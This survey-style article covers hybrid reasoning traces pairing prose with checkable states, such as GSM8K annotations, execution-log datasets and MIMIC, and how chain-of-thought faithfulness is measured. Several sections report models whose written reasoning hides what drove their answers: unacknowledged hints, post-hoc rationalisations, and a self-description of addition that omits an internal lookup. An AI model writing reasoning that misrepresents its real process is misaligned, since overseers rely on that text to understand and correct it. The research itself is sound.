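# Reasoning traces that pair natural-language steps with machine-checkable state

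## What is a hybrid reasoning trace, and why mix language with checkable state?

A hybrid reasoning trace is a synthetic record of step-by-step reasoning that pairs ordinary sentences with formal states a machine can check. The states may be the values of variables in a running program, positions in a search, nodes in a graph of causes and effects, or lines of a proof. The sentences describe the same steps, and their wording can vary without changing the computation. Researchers train language models on these traces and also use them to study whether the reasoning a model writes is the reasoning that produced its answer.

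Hybrid reasoning traces build on chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues proposed prompting models for it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the method as replacing (input, output) examples in the prompt with (input, chain of thought, output) triples. For example, a problem about Roger's tennis balls comes with a worked solution that opens "Roger started with 5 balls", and the model continues in the same style on a new problem. Intermediate steps can greatly affect accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give final answers to school mathematics problems without intermediate steps, and its score dropped from 20.6 to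 5.2 percent.

Better accuracy does not establish that the text shows how the model reached its answer. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark favouring one option, and examines the cases where the hint changes the model's choice. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. These percentages depend on the classification method. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spread over 12.9 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also describes silently corrected errors, where the final answer is right even though following a wrong written step literally would lead to a different one. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*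 (2026) points to work in which written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

These tests mostly lack a full account of the computation to compare the text with. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ground truth in the literature comes mainly from planted hints, which supply one known cue and one predefined behaviour to measure. The hint leaves every other step in the chain of thought unlabelled.

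Synthetic traces fill that gap because a program solves the problem first, so the correct value at each step is known before anyone writes a sentence. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, had two further reasons for building their own data. A model may answer a real-world question by recalling facts from pretraining, and existing questions may contain shortcuts that lead to the right answer without reasoning. Their generator can use fictional categories, so the model has no memorized facts about them to recall. However, the generated states record the correct computation, which may differ from what the model does internally. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call a visible trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism", and that applies even when every label is correct.

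### Why not use symbols alone?

If checking is the aim, a researcher could drop the language. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did exactly this. They trained small models on purely symbolic chains of the form

$$a \times b - c \;\rightarrow\; d - c \;\rightarrow\; o,$$

where $d$ is the product of $a$ and $b$, $o$ is the final result, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Each chain is 11 tokens long (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes), and the whole vocabulary has 101. With so little material, a researcher can change $d$ and see at once whether $o$ follows.

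The drawback is that almost everything characteristic of written reasoning disappears. People and language models vary their wording, leave things ambiguous, add asides, and justify steps as well as performing them. Wang and colleagues use random corruption of the numbers to stand in for some of this, including the ambiguity. That is a rather loose substitute, because a corrupted number has one definite wrong value, whereas an ambiguous sentence has two defensible readings. For example, "three boxes hold four pencils" could mean four in each box or four altogether, and a formal state can record only one of these.

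Another reason to keep the language is that it may make better training data. Cobbe and colleagues collected solutions in prose because they considered it the most generally useful data format. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) had a language model rewrite program logs as prose because they expected the raw logs to hurt generalisation.

### The parts of a hybrid trace

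Let $x$ be a problem. A *generator*, which can be a program, a search procedure, a causal model or a prover, works on $x$ and produces a series of symbolic states:

$$G(x) = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T).$$

The state $s_0$ records what the problem supplies, and each later state follows from the earlier ones under the generator's rules. A *verbaliser*, either a set of templates or a language model, turns the states into sentences:

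$$V(x, s_0, \dots, s_T) = (u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n).$$

The last part is the *alignment*, a mapping $A$ that assigns to each sentence $u_i$ the indices of the states it expresses, so $A(i)$ is a subset of $\{0, 1, \dots, T\}$. If $A(i)$ is empty, $u_i$ expresses no symbolic state and is called *unaligned text*. A hybrid trace consists of the problem, the states, the sentences and the alignment.

$n$ and $T$ need not be equal. One sentence can cover two states, two sentences can describe the same state, an aside adds a sentence without adding a state, and a writer may skip a state because it seems obvious. PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's data set of short logical proofs, uses the simple special case where each proof step yields exactly one sentence, but a language model that paraphrases freely may not follow this pattern.

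People use "faithful" to mean that a step follows from the earlier states, that a sentence matches its state, or that a model's later output depends on the step it wrote, so it helps to keep the parts separate.

### One problem, written four ways

Suppose three boxes hold four pencils each, and the owner gives away five pencils. How many remain? The generator's states are as follows.

```
s0:  boxes = 3, per_box = 4, given_away = 5
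s1:  p = 3 × 4 = 12
s2:  q = 12 − 5 = 7
```

Here $T = 2$. Written as bare states, the trace is complete and a program can re-run it, but it contains no language to study.

A template verbaliser has a fixed pattern for each operation and fills in the numbers:

> Multiply 3 by 4 to get 12. Subtract 5 from 12 to get 7.

Now $n = 2$, with $A(1) = \{1\}$ and $A(2) = \{2\}$. Anyone who has the patterns can reverse them and recover the two operations exactly. The drawback is that every multiplication in the data set will read like this one.

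A free paraphrase might run:

> Multiplying is quicker than counting the pencils one by one. Three boxes of four make twelve. Five go to someone else, which leaves seven.

This version has three sentences. The first justifies the choice of method and expresses no state, so $A(1)$ is empty, while $A(2) = \{1\}$ and $A(3) = \{2\}$. The number 12 is now written as "a dozen", and the subtraction is described as pencils going to someone else. A shorter version could use one sentence ("take five from the dozen in the boxes and seven remain"), giving $n = 1$ and $A(1) = \{1, 2\}$. The states are the same in every version.

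Finally, the text can carry the computation inside it:

> The boxes hold 3 \* 4 = `<<3*4=12>>`12 pencils. Giving away five leaves 12 - 5 = `<<12-5=7>>`7.

The prose around the brackets can vary as much as a writer likes, and a program needs to read only what is between them.

### The GSM8K annotations

The bracket notation comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. GSM8K is an early and widely used example of language mixed with checkable state, but unlike the scheme above, it has no generator that solves each problem first. Human contractors wrote the problems and their solutions, which take two to eight steps, and a combination of hard-coded logic and a fine-tuned language model then added the annotations. Cobbe and colleagues judged this procedure very unlikely to produce a wrong annotation, but it quite often skipped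 lines it could have annotated, so a sentence without an annotation may still contain a computation.

During training, the annotations are ordinary tokens. At test time, when the model writes a well-formed expression inside the brackets, a Python program acts as a calculator, evaluating the expression and replacing the model's own result after the equals sign. If the evaluation fails or takes too long, the model continues without the calculator. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of benchmarks, gives the example of "2+2=5" becoming "2+2=4", but leaves the calculator out so that models do their own arithmetic. This matters for studying the reasoning itself, because when the calculator is on, a correct number in the text is not evidence that the model could compute it.

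The annotations are also easy to audit. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) extracted the formulas with regular expressions (search patterns for text), recomputed them with a standard algebra library, and verified that the results were close to the values in the data.

The annotations in GSM8K solutions verify only arithmetic. One solution contains the phrase `4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies`. The formal part includes the 8 but not the word "dozen", so the annotation would still pass if a writer changed "dozen" to "trays". In the pencil problem, `<<3+4=7>>` would also pass, although adding boxes to pencils makes no sense.

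### Where the state sits

Hybrid traces come in three layouts, which differ in where the symbolic state is stored, and the layout decides what a checker can do.

GSM8K, which puts bracketed calculations in its written solutions, is the standard example of state inside the text. A checker needs only a search pattern and an evaluator, and it can run while the model is still writing, even mid-sentence. Because the model's earlier text is part of its input, a researcher can also edit the state in place and observe what the model writes next. The drawback is an artificial style. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) describes the bracket notation as domain-specific "jargon" that a generalist model would not use by default. Removing the tags leaves ordinary sentences but also removes the state that the checker needs.

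**State beside the text.** Here the sentences are plain prose, and a separate record, which the model never needs to see, holds the states and the alignment. For the free paraphrase above it could look like this:

```
text:       u1 "Multiplying is quicker than counting the pencils one by one."
            u2 "Four in each of three boxes makes a dozen."
            u3 "Five of those go to someone else, which leaves seven."
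states:     s1 {p: 12}    s2 {q: 7}
alignment:  u1 → none     u2 → s1     u3 → s2
```

Logic data sets often take this form. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reproduces a ProverQA entry that has one field for the written reasoning and another that maps natural-language sentences to logical formulas. PrOntoQA's generator produces both a prose trace and a sequence of formal proof steps, and *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) uses the two as parallel views of one proof.

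A checker that has this record can look up the exact state behind any sentence, re-run it and label the step. It can also tell an aside from a computation, which is hard to do from prose alone. However, a sentence may not match its recorded state. If a paraphraser writes "ten" in place of "a dozen", the record still contains $p = 12$ and the states still re-run correctly, so a checker that looks only at the states will pass a false sentence. The record also exists only for text produced by the data-building process, so a new chain of thought written by a trained model comes without one.

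**State recovered afterwards.** Such text has to be translated back into formal terms before a program can check it. Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA to make this possible, generating its sentences from a grammar so simple that a parser can run it in reverse. Given "Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore", the parser returns three logical formulas, and a program tests whether each is provable from what came before. The procedure marks any step it cannot parse as incorrect, so a model that reasoned soundly in unexpected words would lose marks for its phrasing. It works because PrOntoQA's language is so uniform. According to *LAMBADA* (2022), that language is less diverse than the language in ProofWriter, a comparable data set.

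Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification*, used a much more lenient method. They worked with family relations such as (Ashley, daughter, Lillian) and converted each generated sentence into the stored fact closest to it in meaning, as measured numerically. This method can handle varied wording, but it assigns a fact even to a sentence that matches none of them well, so the recovered state can be tidier than the text.

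When a reasoning trace is written in free prose, a language model has to translate it before a program can check it. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), one model turns a chain of thought into typed steps with explicit variable values. A program then executes the calculations, and another call to a language model judges the steps that no program can run. The share of computation steps checked mechanically depended on the subject: it was 80.7 percent on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 2.8 percent on CLUTRR, a test of kinship reasoning. On a separate benchmark of school mathematics solutions, the verifier accepted 9.7 percent of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of the sound ones.

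Some of those mistakes may originate in the translation. A translator that reads the reasoning may hide its faults, for instance by leaving out a condition that the reasoning violates, so Zhong and colleagues extract the problem's conditions in a separate pass, without the chain of thought as input. *SymDiag* (2026) describes translating each step twice, independently, and flagging any step whose translations imply incompatible formal claims. A disagreement suggests that the translation is at fault and the reasoning may be fine. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because both translations could misread "three boxes hold four pencils" as four pencils in total.

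## What does it mean for a hybrid trace to be faithful?

The same reasoning trace can be faithful under one published definition and unfaithful under another. *FACT-E* (2026), which presents a method for scoring chains of thought, defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by the logical dependencies between steps and the correctness of their content. *LIFT* (2025), which presents a training method, counts a trace as faithful if the model's answer causally depends on the steps. If a model wrote out flawless arithmetic but ignored it when answering, the trace would do well under *FACT-E*'s definition and fail under *LIFT*'s. Young's hint test instead measures whether the text acknowledges an influence on the answer.

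Using separate terms for step validity, text-state agreement and causal reliance avoids confusing them. The terms describe different objects, so certifying them takes different tools.

### The three properties and their tests

*Step validity* is a relation between states. Let $R(s_0, \dots, s_{t-1})$ be the set of states that the generator's rules allow after the earlier ones. Step $t$ is valid when

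$$s_t \in R(s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The generator can certify this by re-running the step, regardless of how the trace is worded. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks like this wherever possible, such as verifying arithmetic or checking a proof, and treats a judge working from a rubric as a weaker fallback.

*Text-state agreement* is a relation between a sentence and the states it expresses. Let $m(u_i)$ be the formal content of sentence $u_i$, read in context, and let $s_{A(i)}$ be the joint content of the states that the alignment assigns to it. The sentence agrees with its states when

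$$m(u_i) \equiv s_{A(i)}.$$

The equivalence has to hold in both directions. If the state records 12 pencils, "twelve red pencils" adds a detail that the state lacks, and "more than ten pencils" leaves out the exact count. The property does not apply to unaligned text, which has no corresponding state. Certifying agreement requires an audit of the translation. A program can reverse a template, a person can compare the sentence with the state, or a language model can translate the sentence back into formal terms for a round-trip check. All of these methods depend on the auditor getting $m(u_i)$ right.

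Agreement between a sentence and the recorded state rarely has its own name in the literature, probably because an ordinary chain of thought has no recorded state. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* lists four requirements for a faithful explanation: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, they omit nothing causally important, and they are logically sound. None of these compares a sentence with a state. The closest thing in *Measuring AI Reasoning* is replaying the log of an agent's tool calls to check whether the state the agent claimed matches what it did.

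*Causal reliance* is a relation between a written step and a particular model $M$. A researcher replaces $u_i$ with an altered sentence $u_i'$ and lets the model continue. The model relies on the step if

$$M(\cdot \mid x, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}, u_i) \neq M(\cdot \mid x, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}, u_i'),$$

where $M(\cdot \mid \dots)$ is the probability distribution over the model's later output. Certifying this takes an intervention on the model itself. *LIFT* turns the test into a score,

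$$\log p(a \mid x, u) - \log p(a \mid x, u^{(i)}),$$

where $a$ is the original answer, $u$ the full trace and $u^{(i)}$ the trace with step $i$ changed. A large drop shows that the change mattered, but not where the lost probability went. A hybrid trace allows a stricter test, because the generator can start from the altered state and compute what the answer should become. In the pencil problem (three boxes of four, five given away), changing 12 to 20 should change the answer from 7 to 15. A model that switched to 9 would depend on the step without using it correctly.

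Interventions have their own problems. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* warns that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the model relied on the step. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. The model may have ignored "twenty", or it may have recomputed the product, without writing that down, because "twenty" contradicts the problem. Edits also differ in what they test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes removing steps, which tests whether a model needs its chain of thought, from planting an error, which tests whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next.

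### Each property can fail alone

In the pencil example the correct states are $p = 12$ and $q = 7$. The table varies the first state, the sentence beside it, and how a model responds when a researcher changes the number in that sentence to twenty.

| Recorded state | Sentence | Answer after the edit to twenty | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 12 | "Three boxes of four make thirteen." | 15 | text-state agreement |
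| p = 13 | "Three boxes of four make thirteen." | 15 | step validity |
| p = 12 | "Three boxes of four make twelve." | 7 | causal reliance |

If the sentence says "thirteen" but the state beside it is 12, re-running the states finds no error, because the recorded multiplication is correct. A model that relies on the text will then subtract five from thirteen and write "eight", while the recorded state is 7. One wrong word can therefore make the rest of the text disagree with the states, because the model is using the text it reads.

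If the sentence and the state both give 13 as the result of the multiplication, comparing them reveals no error, but re-running the multiplication does. Suppose the generator then subtracts 5 from 13 and gets 8. The subtraction is valid even though the final answer is wrong, so a checker should flag only the multiplication.

In the last row, the steps, the sentences and the answer of 7 are all correct. The generator confirms the steps and the audit confirms the sentences, but only the edit shows that the model did not use the twelve.

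### Why correct steps do not establish causal reliance

Step validity and text-state agreement depend only on the trace, whereas causal reliance also depends on the model. Two models can therefore produce the same trace and differ in whether they rely on it. Suppose both have written "twelve" and now have to give the answer:

```
Model A:  answer = (number in the sentence) − given_away
Model B:  answer = boxes × per_box − given_away
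```

On every valid and correctly worded trace, the number in the sentence equals boxes × per_box, so the two models give the same answer. If we change the number in the sentence to "twenty", Model A answers 15 and Model B answers 7. Inspecting the unedited trace therefore cannot show which model wrote it or whether that model relied on the sentence.

Wang and colleagues point out that if every training chain is consistent, a model can reach zero loss by computing the answer from the intermediate step, from the original problem, or from a mixture of the two. Their small models did learn to use the step when the data were clean, but the researchers established that by editing the step and observing the answer.

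*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found some internal features that calculated the sum and others that worked like a lookup table, for instance for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. That procedure is valid and gives the right result, so a step checker would accept the description even though it leaves out the lookup.

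Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use information theory to reach the same separation. They call a chain of thought $C$ sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer $A$ (low conditional entropy $H(A \mid C)$). They call it necessary if $A$ causally depends on $C$, which is close to causal reliance as defined here. The pencil trace is sufficient for anyone who can read it, even when Model B wrote it. They note that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone".

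They also require completeness, which none of the three properties covers. A chain $C$ is complete if the prompt $P$ provides almost no further information about the answer $A$ once $C$ is known, written $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. Even if a model's answer depends causally on each written step, including the twelve, a hint elsewhere in the prompt could still influence that answer.

### What a label in a data set can mean

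A trace fixed before a model is trained or run cannot carry a label about that model's internal process, because there is no process to describe when the label is assigned. Testing the trace on one model does not show what label it should carry for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cautions that even the probability of reaching a given answer from a partial trace may not transfer between models.

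A label can, however, record how the trace was produced:

```
step 1:  generator computed p = 12; template wrote the sentence
step 2:  program changed q from 7 to 8; template wrote the sentence to match
```

These labels remain true whichever model later reads the trace, and they can distinguish traces that look the same. Suppose one writer works through the pencil problem and records the steps, while another is given the answer 7 and writes a justification for it. Both might write "Multiply 3 by 4 to get 12. Subtract 5 from 12 to get 7." The label "written after the answer" applies only to the second text, and a reader cannot tell this from the words. Nor can a reader use the label to predict the effect of training, since a model trained on the justification might learn to use every number in it.

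Some ways of producing an answer guarantee that it depends on the written steps. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into Python or another formal language before solving it. If a program then executes the translation, the answer must depend on the code, but the guarantee does not cover how the model chose that code.

### Labelling faithfulness from the text

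In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and have experts label faithfulness by reading each chain of thought. They argue that an average rate of unfaithfulness across thousands of questions does little to help a user judge a single chain of thought. They acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning cannot be observed, but argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible signs, which experts can use as a substitute for the missing ground truth.

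The annotation instructions sort signs of unfaithfulness into two groups. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already reached, for instance by arguing at length for one option and neglecting the rest. In a spurious reasoning chain, the text skips essential steps, reverses a conclusion without explanation, or gives support that has little to do with the answer. Annotators are instructed to judge faithfulness separately from correctness, so a chain with a mistake can still count as faithful.

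The 378 questions cover logic, factual knowledge, algebra and biomedicine, and the chains of thought come from LLaMA3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two annotators with expertise in language-model reasoning labelled each chain independently. They then discussed cases of disagreement or low confidence, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded whatever they could not resolve. Final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 100 as perfect), ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across subjects. Because agreement was measured after the discussions and discards, it shows that two people could reach a consensus, but it is weaker evidence that a new reader would give the same labels.

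| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Annotators labeled about a third of the 1,183 chains "unfaithful", including 23 percent of those with correct answers and 52 percent of those with wrong ones. Correctness and faithfulness were weakly correlated (0.286), so the annotators were evidently judging more than whether the answer was correct.

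Still, they were marking the text. Shen and colleagues define the task as a function $f(q, C)$ of the question and the chain of thought, with no access to the model's computation. The argument about Models A and B implies that such a function can at best predict causal reliance, not certify it. Some of the published examples show how much the labels depend on impression. For a question about an ethnic group whose people love dancing, the stated reason for the label is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

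However, a fluent rationalisation may show no signs of unfaithfulness. Model B writes both steps of the pencil problem in order, with no gaps, so a careful annotator would have no reason to mark it down. If the same model wrote only "so seven remain", which is arguably a more accurate account of a direct calculation, the annotator might mark it as step skipping, the most common sign in the data set. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which satisfy people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning. Annotators who read a trace measure its plausibility much more directly than its faithfulness. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) goes further and suggests that human judgements of faithfulness may be methodologically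 unsound, because people can see so little of the model's computation.

How an unfaithful trace can be detected depends on the kind of failure. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reading the trace is enough to catch silently corrected errors, because the written steps contradict each other. Detecting a hint's influence requires comparing the model's responses to prompts with and without the hint. Detecting hidden shortcuts, such as those a model uses to add 36 and 59, requires access to the model's internals, because the text can be entirely coherent.

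*Legibility is Not Interpretability* offers some indirect evidence of how well readers can tell which steps in a trace influenced the answer. Its experiments sampled 50 continuations from each point in a model's solutions to mathematics problems and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. Two self-checks in one solution read almost alike, yet one left that chance unchanged and the other raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models fine-tuned to find the influential steps from the text reached roughly half the achievable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 percent of it on solutions with correct answers. This measure of influence differs from causal reliance, because a step that the model would have written in some form anyway scores zero even if the answer needs it. Still, the result suggests that influential steps are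 hardest to identify from the text when the answer is correct, which is also when a good rationalisation would be hardest to spot.

The benchmark's results also support this view. On logic questions answered by LLaMA3.1-8B, five tests that altered the reasoning or the answer options agreed with the human labels at kappas between −10.7 and 12.3, close to chance, while a language-model judge reached 45.6. On algebra, planting mistakes did much better, at 54.0 against the judge's 63.2. Shen and colleagues conclude that interventions work only when they alter a causally important step. That may be right, but low scores would also be expected if the annotators and the interventions were measuring different properties. The judge also has an advantage, since its published prompt describes unfaithfulness in the same two categories that the annotators used. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work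 to test whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process. Until someone does, the labels are best read as expert judgements of how a chain of thought looks.

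## How is language tied to a program's run?

A program is a convenient source of symbolic states because running it records the values it computes with very little effort. Researchers have tied prose to programs in two ways. Some run real code and have a language model turn the log into sentences. Others have the language model write its reasoning as a series of function calls with named inputs and outputs, even when nobody could write working code for those functions.

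### Rewriting a log as prose

Jung and colleagues started from PyEdu-R, a collection of Python programs for logic puzzles, mathematics, scientific computation and similar subjects. A language model had later written a problem statement for each program. Jung and colleagues ran the programs under Snoop, a debugging tool that logs each line as it executes, each function call and return, and each change in a local variable. They excluded programs that use random numbers, inputs that were too large, and any run that crashed, took more than five seconds or produced over 300 lines of log.

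One of their examples converts 100 to base 7. Shortened, the log looks like this:

```
call, num = 100
  line 39: if num < 0
  line 41: elif num < 7
  line 44: return str(main_solution(num // 7)) + str(num % 7)
  call, num = 14
    call, num = 2
    returns '2'
  returns '20'
returns '202'
```

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, served as the verbaliser. Its prompt contained the question, the input and the log, with instructions to use the exact values from the log, write no code, and pretend to be solving the problem without a log. A sentence for the first call might read "100 divided by 7 is 14, with remainder 2." The line-by-line log contains the 14 but not the remainder as a separate value, because `num % 7` sits inside a longer expression, so the verbaliser has to do some of the arithmetic itself.

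This produced about 15,000 examples. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on them to produce the rewritten log from the problem, the code and the input. They compared the result with four alternatives. The closest competitor was CodeI/O, an existing method in which a teacher model traces the code without a log and receives feedback only on whether its final output was right. Qwen3-32B was the teacher in both methods, so the main difference is whether it had the log. The scores are averages over seven benchmark results in mathematics, coding, science and general reasoning.

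| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Solution code | 47.2 | 45.7 |
| Raw logs | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Teacher-written reasoning | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Rewritten logs | 58.5 | 61.5 |

Training on the raw logs badly hurt performance, although they contain the same states as the rewritten ones. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between logs and natural-language reasoning, and the individual scores support that explanation. After training on raw logs, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.5 to 3.1 on the mathematics part of LiveBench, a broad benchmark, but only from 86.4 to 84.8 on MATH500, a set of competition problems. If the model had lost its mathematical ability, both scores would have collapsed, so the training probably disrupted how it writes answers more than its ability to solve problems.

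The advantage of the rewritten logs over the teacher's reasoning is much smaller, at 1.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for Qwen3-8B, and depends heavily on the subject. The 4B model's largest gain over no training was 5.9 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, but training on the teacher's reasoning produced almost exactly the same gain. The logs seem to have helped most with coding. On LiveBench's coding questions, the 8B model scored 45.8 before training, 37.1 after training on the teacher's reasoning, and 58.2 after training on the rewritten logs. This benchmark accounts for over half of the 8B model's average improvement.

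The models' responses on LiveBench also got shorter. The average fell from 8,804 to 7,068 tokens for the 4B model and from 9,030 to 6,289 for the 8B model, and fewer responses reached the length limit.

### How accurate were the rewritten steps?

Jung and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to compare the final outputs in their data with the known answers. By this check, 98.3 percent were correct, against 87.3 percent for the teacher-written set. They also used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to look for errors in the intermediate steps of 200 randomly chosen samples. Accuracy was 91.5 percent for the rewritten logs and 73.0 percent for the teacher-written reasoning.

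The 18.5-point gap is good evidence that having the log helps the writer. The 91.5 percent is harder to interpret. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 200 (183 and 146), which suggests that o3 judged each trace as a whole and failed it for a single bad step. If so, and if o3 judged correctly, about one trace in twelve contains a false step despite a correct log. The description of the audit mentions no comparison with the Snoop log. Without the log, an error-finder can catch a sentence that is mathematically wrong, but it could miss one that is true and still departs from the recorded state. It is also unclear what the samples were, because the text describes them as generated training data while the caption of the results table refers to LiveBench.

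Jung and colleagues give two examples of what the log adds. In the first, the task is to list every ordering of the letters h, r and f. The teacher's trace has "rhn" instead of "rhf" in an intermediate step but still ends with the correct list, so checking only the output would have missed the error.

The second example is less convincing. Seventeen people stand in a circle, every third person leaves, and the question is who remains. The teacher's trace uses a standard formula and gives 11, which Jung and colleagues mark as wrong. The rewritten log simulates the removals one by one and gives 13. But when three people are left, it computes (3 + 2) % 3 as 0, when the correct value is 2. With the correct value, the same procedure would remove person 13 and then person 4, leaving person 11, which is the teacher's answer. The paper does not print the log for this example, so the mistake could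 come from the verbaliser or from a program that doesn't implement the problem as described. Either way, an instruction to copy exact values did not prevent a false step, and the paper was published with the mistake in it.

### Checking the narration against the log

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reversed the order of work for their data set, TracePile. A language model first narrates a program's run, and the narration is then checked against the log. With 2.6 million samples and about 19 billion tokens, TracePile is far larger than Jung and colleagues' set. The programs come from competition submissions, implementations of 30 classical algorithms, and solver code for mathematical problems.

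The narrator model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, receives a question, the code, and two human-written examples of the style. Some questions ask for the program's output, while others ask about its internal state, such as the contents of a stack after a particular step. For algorithmic tasks, the model must also list the intermediate states in JSON, a structured data format. A program compares this list with the states recorded by instrumented code or by the algorithm's own data generator, and Chen and colleagues discard samples that do not match. Because the model often fails on hard problems, it gets five attempts at each.

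This filter can catch a model's mistakes in tracking the computation, but it has three gaps. First, it checks only the JSON, so a sample could describe the wrong stack in a sentence, list the right one in the JSON, and pass. Second, for the mathematical problems, which make up 45 percent of the samples, the JSON contains only the final result. Third, Chen and colleagues converted the JSON back into natural language after the check, and the main paper describes no audit of the finished prose. They added this step because they found that models trained on the JSON version wrote malformed output on some other tasks.

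Further pretraining on TracePile raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across nine mathematics benchmarks from 57.4 to 64.8. The stronger Qwen-2.5-7B gained only 1.2 points on average, and its score on one of the nine, MATH, fell from 50.9 to 44.8. These scores reflect the effect of the whole data set, so they cannot show whether accurate narration mattered or whether the models mainly benefited from seeing so many worked algorithms.

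### Logging only a few points

A line-by-line log is long, and most of it is of little interest to a reader. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents MIMIC, a pipeline built from about 10,000 competition problems, in which a language model chooses what to log. The model inserts print statements, or probes, into a program that has already passed the competition's tests. Its instructions suggest 5 to 15 places, for instance after sorting the data or when the best value so far changes, and cap the log at 20 lines. The probes must not affect the computation, so removing their lines from the output should leave exactly what the original program printed.

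MIMIC also hides the program from the model that will later train on the data. Zhang and colleagues found that contest-style wording prompted a model to reproduce memorised code instead of reasoning. A Qwen3 model tried to write code in 38.7 percent of cases when given the original problem statements, but in only 0.7 percent when the same tasks were embedded in everyday stories. The written reasoning therefore has to refer to the story, while the states record the program's variables.

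The verbaliser is Qwen3.5-27B, which also does the rest of the synthesis. It receives the story, the correct answer, the instrumented code and the program's output. It rejects the sample if the output's final answer differs from the correct one. Otherwise, it writes the reasoning, with instructions to pick the most informative log lines and "fill in the reasoning between them".

An example from the paper shows how much filling in this can involve. An archive has to join five text fragments, *zb*, *f*, *z*, *qk* and *q*, so that the result comes first alphabetically. The log has four lines:

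```
input:    zb, f, z, qk, q
sorted:   f, qk, q, zb, z
joined:   fqkqzbz
answer:   fqkqzbz
```

The written reasoning has seven steps, which give a rule for ordering two fragments and apply it to four pairs, noting for instance that "fqk" comes before "qkf". All four comparisons are correct, but no probe recorded any of them. The nearest recorded state is the sorted list, which supports all four. If the verbaliser had written a false comparison but still listed the fragments in the right order, the sample would have passed, because the pipeline compares only final answers.

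The recorded states reappear in training as a reward, which gives a model partial credit for getting part of the way through a problem. If the reference solution has $K$ steps and the model completes $k$ of them, the reward is

$$r = \frac{k}{K}.$$

Zhang and colleagues say that this avoids relying on an external, fallible neural network. But according to their appendix, another language model, Qwen3-4B, reads each response and decides how many steps it completed. The reference values are reliable, but a language model judges whether the prose matches them. The reward still seems useful, since Qwen3-8B trained with it averaged 65.2 on general reasoning, compared with 63.8 for a reward based only on the final answer.

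The next table compares how the three data sets connect their sentences to the log.

| | Jung and colleagues | TracePile | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | Every executed line, call, return and variable change | Intermediate states for algorithms, final result for mathematics | At most 20 lines from chosen points |
| How the prose arises | A model rewrites the log | A model narrates the code, and a program checks its JSON | A model selects log lines and fills the gaps |
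| Audit of the finished prose | o3 judged 200 samples | None described in the main paper | None in the described pipeline |

The available comparison does not settle which approach trains better reasoners. Zhang and colleagues report that MIMIC beat a method they call ExecGrounded, apparently that of Jung and colleagues, by 61.6 to 47.2 on general reasoning with Qwen3-4B. They tested with the model's extended thinking turned off, while Jung and colleagues tested with it on, which may explain why the same method improved the model in one paper and harmed it in the other. The figures for CoE, Chen and colleagues' name for their format, are identical to those for training on raw competition problems in another table of Zhang and colleagues' paper, so it is unclear what data the CoE model was trained on.

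### Steps that Python cannot run

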